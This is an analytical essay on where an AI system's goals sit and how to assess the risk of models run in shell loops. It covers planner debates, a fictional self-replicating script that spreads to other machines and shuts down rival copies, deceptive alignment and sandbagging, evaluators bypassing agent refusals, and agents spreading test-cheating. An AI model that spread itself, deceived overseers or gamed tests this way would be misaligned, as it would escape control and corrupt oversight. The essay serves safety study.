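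Ngo next proposed a planner that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this made sense and might be noticeably less dangerous, but said that someone could get a plan for the real world by describing the real situation to the planner, without changing anything inside it. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, said some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous, and was therefore likely to be dangerous in many ways itself.

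Hubcap contains almost exactly that line, which passes the model's output to the shell. But Yudkowsky was talking about a planner that searches through courses of action for one with a good outcome, which makes it an optimiser in the strict sense already. He didn't mean the language models of the time. He thought GPT-3 mostly combined shallow memorised patterns, and he doubted that larger versions alone would become the kind of AI he feared. His argument was that a strong planner stays dangerous without the step that executes its plans, and it doesn't follow that adding this step makes every predictor dangerous.

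In Yudkowsky's view, the danger depends on how much work it takes to find a plan that succeeds, whoever carries it out. His example is the shell command `echo "Hey Richard, go save the world!"`, which prints a plan for saving the world. The command is safe because finding that plan took no work.

One reader found the remark shallow because a loaded gun is also one trigger pull away from killing someone, yet anyone who understands guns can explain which operations fire it and which don't. The reader found arguments about mesa-optimisers more persuasive because they include an account of how the failure would come about. This is a fair objection to the remark by itself, which covers how close the planner is to acting but not why its plans would be harmful.

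### Plans that work and plans that people accept

In the discussion that followed, another participant argued that separating planning from execution only makes humans part of the machinery that executes the plan. The objector replied that an operator can stop reading a plan for making paperclips if its first step is to manipulate the operator. The other participant answered that a competent AI would not write a plan that it predicted would fail in this way.

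Much depends on how the planner scores its plans. It could rank them by how well they would work if someone carried them out, or by how well things would go if it showed them to people. With some invented numbers, these can lead to different choices:

| Plan | Works if carried out | Chance that people approve it | Works if shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless plan | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Harmful plan, honestly described | 80% | 10% | 8% |
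| Harmful plan, misleadingly described | 80% | 95% | 76% |

A planner that uses the first score ranks the harmful plan highest, but a misleading description wouldn't raise that score, so a careful reader has a good chance of noticing the harm. A planner that uses the second score chooses the misleading description. The objector was thinking of the first kind of planner and saw no reason for a search program to consider the effect of displaying its results.

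The reply was that the first kind wouldn't last, because developers who saw manipulative plans would correct the planner, and each correction would train it towards plans that people accept. Another participant said that developers would get unpleasant plans if they rewarded every plan that sounded effective, but would encourage manipulation if they rewarded only the plans that looked nice. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky whether training could at least make a system spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that could design advanced nanotechnology.

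So the missing mechanism does involve training. A search for effective plans can turn up harmful ones wherever the goal is held, but the planner is pushed to hide the harm only if something scores its output by how people react. In the disk script, the scoring could come from reinforcement learning on people's ratings or from an outer loop that keeps whatever the user approves.

### Harmful plans without an agent

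*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, explains why effective plans might tend to be harmful. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Many of the best plans involve acquiring resources, since resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values, which are complicated and don't affect the ranking. There is no agent in this example, but a user who asked an oracle for a hundred plans and read them all carefully might still not find an acceptable one.

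A reply, evidently by Ngo, replaces curing cancer with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, which programs play very well without acquiring anything. We therefore can't use it to determine whether curing cancer is more like playing chess or taking over the galaxy. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. The answer was that this might be true but doesn't explain why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

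Wentworth's list may also not apply directly to a language model, because a pretrained model draws from the kinds of plans people write down rather than evenly from all the plans that would work. Few people clear a disk by taking over other computers. An outer search such as best-of-n can move the model only a little way from ordinary human plans at each step, though much further over a whole run. The plain disk script therefore stays close to those plans, and Wentworth's argument applies more strongly as search is added, either by code around the model or by training that builds search into it.

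### A predictor that writes its own loop

Yudkowsky started from a strong planner. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac tried to show that a model without one could lead to the same danger. Veedrac imagines a very good text predictor, lightly tuned to answer questions, for which one forward pass is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no desires, no memory between runs, and no information about what day it is or whom it is working for. In effect, Veedrac assumes that the model isn't a mesa-optimiser.

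The model's owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a shell script. Simplified, Veedrac's script works like this:

```
background = "This script is for getting lots of paperclips by tomorrow.
              It can call the model."
ideas = model(background + "List some ideas.")

for each idea in ideas:
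    code = model(background + "Write code for this idea: " + idea)
    run_in_shell(code)
```

A programmer wrote hubcap's loop, but in this story the model writes the loop too. Veedrac explains that the model only has to write what a knowledgeable helper might suggest, which requires no hidden motive. Such a helper would know that language models can turn ideas into programs. The model has to guess the command for calling itself, because it has no information about how its owner runs it. The script in the essay also misspells a variable, so its second request would leave out the idea.

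If the owner runs the script, it might crash, or it might order far too many paperclips. In Veedrac's third possibility, one of the calls returns a suggestion for improving the script, such as telling later calls how much time is left. To carry this out, a program has to write a new version of its parent, and the new version can contain further improvements. The programs use the owner's command history to reach other machines and spread to them. Most duplicate each other's work, until one starts storing results in a database, becomes much better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and all the development happens in the programs and prompts around it.

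Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and that an agent only puts this ability to use. In the comments, Veedrac gives the example of a dog, which is an agent with goals but isn't made dangerous by that. Forbidding agents would not be enough. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling a different model. If the owner wants only advice about building a factory, the best advice may be to build a self-replicating one, which someone could later reprogram to kill everyone.

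Later experiments support the first part of the story. In the *Self-Taught Optimizer* experiments, GPT-4 wrote programs that called GPT-4, and explaining this doesn't require assuming that it had a goal of its own. The runaway part is more speculative. One reader doubted that a model with no conception of itself could recognise that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. Veedrac answered that the prompts could contain this information, since earlier programs in the chain write them. That is plausible, but the model must already be good enough for most of its changes to be improvements, and GPT-3.5 did not meet this condition in the same experiments.

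Another reader asked how one program could shut down the others. Veedrac explained that they all run with the same permissions, so any of them can issue the command. Whatever the model's weights contained, an administrator could have prevented the shutdown by giving each program a separate, restricted account.

Readers also questioned whether highly optimised answers are dangerous in themselves. One pointed out that measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision produces only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that optimisation is safe in a narrow domain, where there is little room for surprising solutions, but added that a baseball sufficiently optimised for speed would end the world. Freeing ten gigabytes is a fairly narrow task, but a shell is a very broad domain, since almost anything a computer can do is a possible way to free them.

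### Thinking while acting

One commenter rejected Veedrac's separation of ability from agency, arguing that people have to think while they carry out a plan and that it is misleading to picture a complete plan that a simple mechanism then executes. The commenter accepted that an oracle and an agent might differ by a single line in the limit of very advanced systems, but thought that reasoning from this limit would confuse people about realistic ones.

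Veedrac replied that the story involves no complete plan. The model produces each action when it is needed. Still, being able to think of a good next action, given what has happened so far, is different from being an agent that takes it.

In hubcap, this ability comes from the weights, and the loop takes the action. Veedrac is right that the loop can be very simple, but as the critic rightly says, the model needs to do more than write good plans in advance. It also has to cope with its own earlier mistakes, and self-conditioning and self-delusion make this harder. Ngo imagined a similar case in 2021, in which a system does good scientific work for a few hours but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because training never required it to work for that long.

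One line of shell is therefore enough to turn a pretrained model into an agent, though often a poor one. Developers improve the agent by training it on its own rollouts, which is also the kind of training most likely to put goals into the weights. An agent trained this way may have a second goal in addition to the one in its prompt, which complicates the claim that the location of the goal matters little.

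### Someone has to run the script

In the story's actual ending, the owner reads the script, decides it is too unpredictable, and doesn't run it. Veedrac mentions the obvious inference that non-agents must be much safer, because an intelligent agent that wanted the script to run would not make it easy to refuse. The owner's refusal is a real safeguard, and it depends on what is in the weights, because a model with an objective of its own might have written a script that looked harmless.

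But an owner's caution protects only that owner's computer. A commenter noted that programmers were already using GPT-3 to operate a terminal in plain English, and predicted that "someone is going to run that code". In a 2023 discussion of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, another commenter described turning an oracle into an agent with an external event loop that repeatedly asks the oracle what a hypothetical agent would do, forwards that agent's requests to the internet, and returns the results to the oracle. The commenter thought that Bing's model was too weak for this to be very dangerous, but that someone would eventually try it with any model open to the public. A script could also pass messages much faster than a person could by hand.

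Suppose each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running such a loop recklessly. With 10,000 independent users, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A developer can't prevent this by building a predictor with no goals, because the goal comes from whoever writes the prompt.

### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They use "language agent" to mean a system that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals in plain language. They argue that such goals are easier to inspect and correct than goals produced by training. If the disk script starts deleting the wrong files, the user can read the goal, the plan and the log, then change a sentence. There is no comparably simple way to correct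 a mesa-objective.

One worry is that the language model might have goals of its own and use the agent to pursue them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this would be difficult for a model like GPT-4, which answers separate requests from huge numbers of people and retains nothing between them. The model would have to work out that a request came from an agent able to act in the world, form a plan for manipulating that agent, and store the plan somewhere it could recover it later but observers would not notice it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind designs that split the agent's thinking into small requests, such as scoring the importance of each of several sentences, which reveal little about where they came from.

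A critic replied that a highly intelligent agent has to learn from its own experience of solving problems. This experience goes either into the weights, so that the model knows about the agent, or into the prompts, which then describe the agent openly. For example, a prompt might list the ideas that have already failed, and these might be exactly the ideas the model would have produced first. The critic thought even a moderately intelligent model could guess from this that it was running in a loop.

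In hubcap the model has nothing to guess, because its instructions describe it as a coding agent and each return code shows that a command ran. The simplest shell loop therefore lacks the first of the three obstacles.

The critic also suggested that a model doesn't have to store a plan if it would arrive at the same plan again whenever it read similar text. It would only have to avoid changing the context in ways that led to a different plan. If each call had an independent 99% chance of recovering the plan, the model would have an 82% chance of recovering it twenty times in a row. At 90% per call, the chance would be only 12%.

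The critic conceded that if a model's weights stay fixed and nobody has trained it as an agent, it can probably store information only where people can see it. So Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is strongest for a pretrained model in a loop, and weaker for current coding agents, which developers do train as agents.

A readable goal also helps only if it guides the system, and altering the scratchpad note only partly tests whether it does. People can overlook a mistake in plain language as easily as in code. The programmer who forgot to mention the photographs in the scoring function could have left them out of the prompt too.

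### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another proposal is to change the predictor itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system called *Scientist AI*. Its world model generates theories to explain observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system is meant to help scientists and check the actions of other AI systems without having goals of its own.

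The proposal divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. It holds that an AI needs all three to cause the loss of control that the paper warns about, so removing one would prevent most such cases. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else decides between them. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities isn't goal-directed, but one that artificially doubles the weight of one class has a preference. A pretrained language model isn't goal-directed by this standard, although instruction tuning and reinforcement learning typically make it so.

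The paper acknowledges that people can still use an untuned language model, or Scientist AI itself, in a goal-directed way by running it in a loop. In hubcap, the weights already supply intelligence, the shell adds affordances, and the GOAL line adds a preference. The context also provides the persistent state that the paper says is necessary for pursuing a goal.

The proposed defence is a *guardrail*, a copy of the system that estimates how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high. Bengio and colleagues later defined the test more precisely, comparing the log-odds of harm if the system gives its answer with the log-odds if it gives none. Suppose the chance of losing photographs is 0.1% if the disk script does nothing and 1% if it runs a certain command. The difference is

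ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3

so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the command. This works only if the guardrail is part of the loop. Someone who has a copy of the weights can write a loop without one, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that technical measures have to be combined with laws and treaties.

A predictor without goals would still be a better basis for such a guardrail. A model with a mesa-objective could underestimate the harm from commands that served that objective, and anyone relying on it would approve them. Rewriting the prompt or adding a second copy of the same model might not help. This danger does depend on what is in the weights, and it is the one Bengio and colleagues set out to rule out in 2026.

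They call their rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers *consequence-invariant* training. Under this rule, developers may not even choose between saved versions by how well each performed after deployment. At any stage of training, the central result bounds the probability of getting a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C measures how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

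They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. To help a dangerous plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions while still explaining the data well. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal favouring such a pattern.

Training might still produce an inner optimiser of the kind described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Bengio and colleagues argue that the bound holds regardless of the optimiser's origin, because an inner optimiser would have to produce the same rare pattern of errors to do harm. They admit that one could in principle remain hidden in the weights, giving coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The explanations are supposed to make this difficult, because training penalises a stated argument whose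 probabilities are inconsistent, but a network could also have internal representations that never appear in its explanations.

The weakest point is the assumption that C is small. If planning machinery helps a network predict, training will favour it for improving accuracy, even if nothing rewards the consequences of the predictions. C would be large if that machinery often came with goals of its own. Experiments that found planning in text-trained models have so far shown no sign of such goals, but none of them tested for it. Bengio and colleagues also specify how the training data must separate facts from claims, but they don't give a finished algorithm for doing so.

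The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. These exclusions cover many of the dangers in a shell. An agent can delete the wrong file without any coordinated pattern of errors, and a user who wants to damage a computer can ask an honest predictor how to do it. Scientist AI would therefore make a hidden objective less likely, but it would not make hubcap safe to run.

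### Which goals can cause which harms

A *badly specified goal* is one whose wording or scoring allows results that people didn't want. All three kinds of goal can be badly specified, but people can correct them in different ways. If a prompt to free space doesn't say to keep the photographs, the user can add that instruction. But if training rewarded free space and ignored the photographs, and the model learned an objective of freeing space, a better prompt might not be enough.

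A capable model can be misused without having a mesa-objective, because a user can put a harmful goal in the prompt. Post-training may have made the Assistant unwilling to help, but the user can sometimes get round this by prompting the model to play a different character. Whoever trains a model could also plant a mesa-objective on purpose.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists self-preservation and control over one's environment as *instrumental goals*, meaning goals that help achieve almost any other goal. An agent told to free disk space might disable the backup program because the program keeps writing files, or stop the user from ending the script too early. This reasoning also applies to prompted goals, because it depends on how useful these steps are, not on where the goal came from. A predictor imitating an administrator is less likely to take such steps than a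 planner, because administrators seldom do. But the paper warns that a system that only imitates people could imitate their instinct for self-preservation while having advantages no person has, such as the ability to run many copies of itself.

*Deceptive alignment* depends most clearly on where the goal is held. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing to protect a different objective, which it will pursue later. That objective must therefore already exist during training and survive a change of prompt. A goal that a user types in after training can't have affected the model's behaviour during training. It could still produce deception within one run, for example if the prompt asks the system to pass an inspection and then delete the logs. A simulated character may also behave better when the text suggests that someone is watching, because many people do. Replacing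 the text usually removes that character, unless post-training has made it the model's default.

| | Prompted goal | Simulated character's goal | Mesa-objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes it** | Editing the prompt, and any files or messages that repeat the goal | Text that makes another character more likely; further training if the character is the default | Further training or direct changes to the weights |
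| **Does it survive a new prompt?** | No, unless the system has copied it elsewhere | Usually not, but a default character often returns | Yes, though it may be active only in some contexts |
| **Could the model behave differently under test?** | Yes, if the goal gives a reason to and the context reveals the test | Yes, if such a character would behave differently when watched | Yes, across many prompts, if the model can recognise tests |
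| **Harm from a badly specified goal** | Yes; people can correct the wording | Yes; the character may misread the request or have harmful aims of its own | Yes; correcting the prompt may not help |
| **Misuse** | Yes, directly | Yes, if a user calls up a willing character | Possible if someone plants the objective in training, but not necessary |
| **Harmful means to an end** | Yes, if the system is capable enough | Yes, including means copied from people or fiction | Yes, possibly against the prompted goal |
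| **Deceptive alignment** | No, though deception within a run is possible | Only if the character and its goal persist through training | Yes; this is the standard case |

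## Assessing a pretrained model that others can put in a loop

A model given a goal in its prompt can do most kinds of harm in a shell even if it has no objective of its own. Showing that a pretrained model is only a predictor is therefore not enough to show that it is safe to release. The developer would also have to show that nobody could easily build a dangerous system from the weights.

Let S be the set of all systems that people could afford to build from a model, with any prompt, loop, tools and further training. Evaluators can test only some of these, a smaller set T. Since every system in T is also in S,

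highest risk in T ≤ highest risk in S

Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous by finding one dangerous system built with it. To argue that the model is safe, they need both tests that found no danger and a reason to believe that untested systems would not be much more capable than the tested ones.

### What a model shows without a loop

Evaluators can measure some properties of a pretrained model without running it in a loop. They can test whether it knows which folders are safe to empty, or give it a log that ends in an error and judge the next command it writes. They should present these tests as documents for the model to continue. Researchers can also look for goals inside the model, although in models trained on text they have so far found little more than plans for the next few words.

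| Property | What tests of the model alone can show | What only a running system shows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows what a command does | Whether it looks up what it doesn't know |
| Skill at one step | How good its next command is after a given log | How mistakes add up, and whether it recovers from its own |
| Internal goals | Signs of a goal in the activations | Whether the goal changes what happens over a long run |
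| Persistence | Almost nothing | How long it keeps working towards a goal |
| Effects of many copies | Very little | Whether copies share work or imitate each other's misconduct |

Suppose a system completes a certain task in 5% of attempts. A test with one attempt would probably record a failure. But someone with a reliable way to check the result could make twenty independent attempts, and would succeed with probability

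1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real attempts are seldom independent, as noted with the earlier retry calculation, and the quality of the checker matters just as much. Suppose the checker passes every correct result but also 10% of the wrong ones. A loop that stops at the first result to pass will end with a correct one only 33% of the time, compared with 5% without a checker.

Evaluators can accidentally give a system a checker that its users won't have. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a test measures something different if evaluators use the true answers to decide when the system should stop. It also recommends counting both the errors a system fixes and the correct answers it spoils when asked to reconsider. But for some dangerous tasks, the user does have a nearly perfect checker. For example, someone trying to break into a computer can easily tell whether a password worked.

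### The first tests of GPT-4 in a loop

ARC Evals, a group now called METR, began testing whole systems when GPT-4 was new. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. As in hubcap, a loop added each action and its result to the next prompt. The simplest agent could only run shell commands and write down its reasoning. The others could also browse the web and delegate sub-tasks to new copies of themselves.

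The twelve tasks concerned *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability to earn money, acquire computers, install copies of itself on them and change strategy when something fails. All four agents found a password in a file system, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks, such as counting the dogs in a picture. One agent had to use a deceptive email to get the login details of a student who had agreed to take part. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

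The test measured ability, not willingness, so human overseers overrode refusals. If an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, they changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan and let the model continue from there, which was usually enough to get past the refusal. Some other failures came from how the model and the loop interacted. For example, agents sometimes wrote their own stop marker in the middle of a command, and the loop then cut the command short.

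Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate themselves. They also thought casual users were highly unlikely to get close with the same models unless they could fine-tune them. But they warned that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because better loops, custom tools or more training could make the same model more capable.

The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version with less fine-tuning, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate. This is some evidence that training a model to be an assistant can also make it a better agent. A developer who tests a pretrained model and finds that it makes a poor agent has learned little about how it will perform after somebody else has trained it to follow instructions.

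### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR later developed a continuous scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to research problems that take experts a working day or more. They timed skilled people on most of these and ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the agent's horizon, the fitted probability of success is

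P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On average the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed tasks of about 55 minutes half the time and tasks of about 20 minutes 80% of the time. Putting these into the formula gives β ≈ 1.4 and a 9% chance of completing a five-hour task. With a reliable checker, twenty independent attempts would raise that chance to 85%.

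Kwa and colleagues included two models that had only been pretrained. One of them, GPT-2, could not read enough text at once to run in METR's loop, so the researchers assumed it would fail all the longer tasks. Its two-second horizon comes from short questions, such as which of four files probably contains a password.

The other was davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, which did run in the loop and also scored zero on the longer tasks. In one run, the loop sent a reminder to put each command between tags in angle brackets. The model instead wrote `bash > touch test.txt` and followed it with several more commands. A loop that presented the task as a shell log, as described earlier, might have got a usable command from it. A model this old would probably still have failed most of the tasks, but its score of zero measures the model and loop together. Evaluators who put a much stronger pretrained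 model in a loop written for chat models could seriously underestimate what it can do.

Some abilities appear only in such runs. Kwa and colleagues sorted the failures of two later models by cause. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

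The time-horizon scale is uneven, which makes it hard to add a safety margin in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. At the top of the scale, METR has run short of tasks. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a reply apparently from METR accepted that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already too long for METR's tests to measure accurately.

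### How much a better loop or more training can add

METR's loops are simple, and readers often suspect that commercial ones would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. One of METR's loops, ReAct, works much like hubcap. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions and rate them, then executes the highest-rated one, so it is a form of best-of-n.

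| Model | METR's loop | Commercial loop | How often the commercial loop came out ahead when METR resampled the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. Being designed for work with a person may have hurt the commercial loops' performance. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user.

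*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the loop around a model moved its pass rate by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to forty. This matters for safety because using fewer tokens per attempt allows more attempts. If two loops each succeed on 5% of attempts but one uses a fortieth of the tokens, someone with a token budget for one attempt with the first loop may be able to make forty with the second. With a reliable checker, forty independent attempts would yield at least one success 87% of the time.

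An attacker usually has a particular job in mind, and a loop made for that kind of job may also have an advantage. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that loops designed for particular benchmarks can outperform a general-purpose loop that acts by writing Python code.

An earlier survey suggests that evaluators need a larger margin for better loops than these results might imply. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed *post-training enhancements*, which include tools, prompting methods, loops, selection among several answers, and fine-tuning on new data. It expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement. Most of the enhancements gave a gain of more than five,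 and some more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues compared models with and without an enhancement, whereas METR compared one competent loop with another, using models that had already had extensive post-training. A small margin may be reasonable for a current coding model on ordinary software tasks. But a model that has only been pretrained has yet to receive most of these gains, and anyone with the weights and a modest budget can try to add them. Comparing loops on post-trained models therefore provides very little evidence about how large a pretrained model's margin should be.

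### Open models and worst-case training

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model in any loop without supervision, train away its refusals or teach it new skills, and the developer can't take the weights back. An assessment before release should therefore test the model after the kinds of further training that people with bad intentions might give it.

OpenAI tried this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes *malicious fine-tuning*, in which the researchers made gpt-oss as capable as they could in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises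 in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Both versions had tools and training suited to their tasks, so the tests covered much more of S than running the original model in a loop would have.

The maliciously trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability in either field. Compared with other open models, it might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology evaluations, and an internal safety group reviewed the tests. These results contributed to the decision to release.

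Comparing the model with OpenAI's "High" level gives a stronger argument for release than comparing it with other open models, because it concerns what the model itself can do. Every developer in turn can use the comparison with other open models as a reason to think that one release adds little. Yet if each new model is only 3% more capable than the best one already available, 24 releases will double the capability that anyone can download.

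OpenAI's test was also limited to the training methods of 2025, while the weights will remain available as methods improve. OpenAI had already post-trained gpt-oss, so a developer who repeats the test on a purely pretrained model will first have to teach it to follow instructions and use tools, since that is the most obvious thing other people would do with it.

### Hosted models

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send it requests. Each user still writes the prompt and the loop, as with hubcap, so an assessment has to consider the same kinds of loop as for an open model.

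In this case, the provider can see the requests, limit them, block accounts or withdraw the model. In the earlier example, a limit of five attempts per account would reduce the chance of success from 64% to 23%. But a user with ten accounts could make fifty attempts and have a 92% chance of success. An assessment that relies on such limits should therefore test ways to get round them. Providers may also offer fine-tuning, which widens the range of systems evaluators have to consider.

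A provider that can't rule out theft of its model's weights needs to know how dangerous the model would be without the hosted safeguards, even if it never plans to publish the weights. Kinniment and colleagues designed their replication threshold to be useful even if somebody had stolen the model, so they did not require an agent to steal its own weights.

### Misconduct that spreads between agents

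None of Kwa and colleagues' tasks involved interaction with other autonomous agents. But anyone who can run one loop can run hundreds and let them read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of setup, with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models.

The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

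When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that contained each teammate's latest code and a label showing whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents that saw them cheated.

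A model's honesty without bad examples was also a poor guide to how it would respond to them:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Of these three models, gpt-4.1 cheated least before seeing an example of cheating, but after a single example it cheated more than gpt-5.6-terra. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

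Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after the same three rounds. Cheating doesn't always spread, since nobody cheated on a second problem.

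Only the text in the context changed, while the weights stayed the same. This resembles the earlier prompts full of poor conduct, but the agents weren't necessarily imitating. An agent that pursues a goal could also conclude from an accepted cheat that nobody enforces the rule. Vaid suggests that the label works as permission and that the code provides a method. Merely telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, which supports the permission explanation.

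That result means an evaluator could in principle expose the weakness with one agent, by giving it the right sentence or an invented team file. The usual test of a lone agent with a clean context does not reveal it, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. The size of the effect in real use is uncertain, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

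### How EU law separates models from systems

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes the model from what people build with it. According to the recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. By this reasoning, hubcap turns a model into a system. The Act's definition of a system allows for "explicit or implicit" objectives, so it applies whether the goal is in the prompt or in the weights. The rules for general-purpose models still apply after someone builds the model into a system.

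A company can use the boundary between model and system to try to avoid responsibility. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, whose facial recognition system drew on up to three billion images. When regulators objected that the system violated privacy, the company answered that the algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ between these places. The claim that a model is "only a predictor" has the same weakness as Clearview's answer, because it describes one component and leaves out what that component does in the whole system.

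Model developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply only to providers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

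Formally, these safety rules apply to models, not systems. But the chapter also says assessments should include the software people may foreseeably integrate a model into and the computing power available when it runs. That comes close to requiring a claim about S, although it covers only what is reasonably foreseeable.

The Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as better loops, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, to avoid underestimating a model. They must also reduce the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They must match the efforts of people likely to misuse the model, and use loops and tools that match its expected use. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements.

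The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with these requirements. The methods it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and biological and chemical tests that count a success in any of five attempts. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all published model weights, aren't on the list. The Act still applies to them, and they have to show compliance in some other way.

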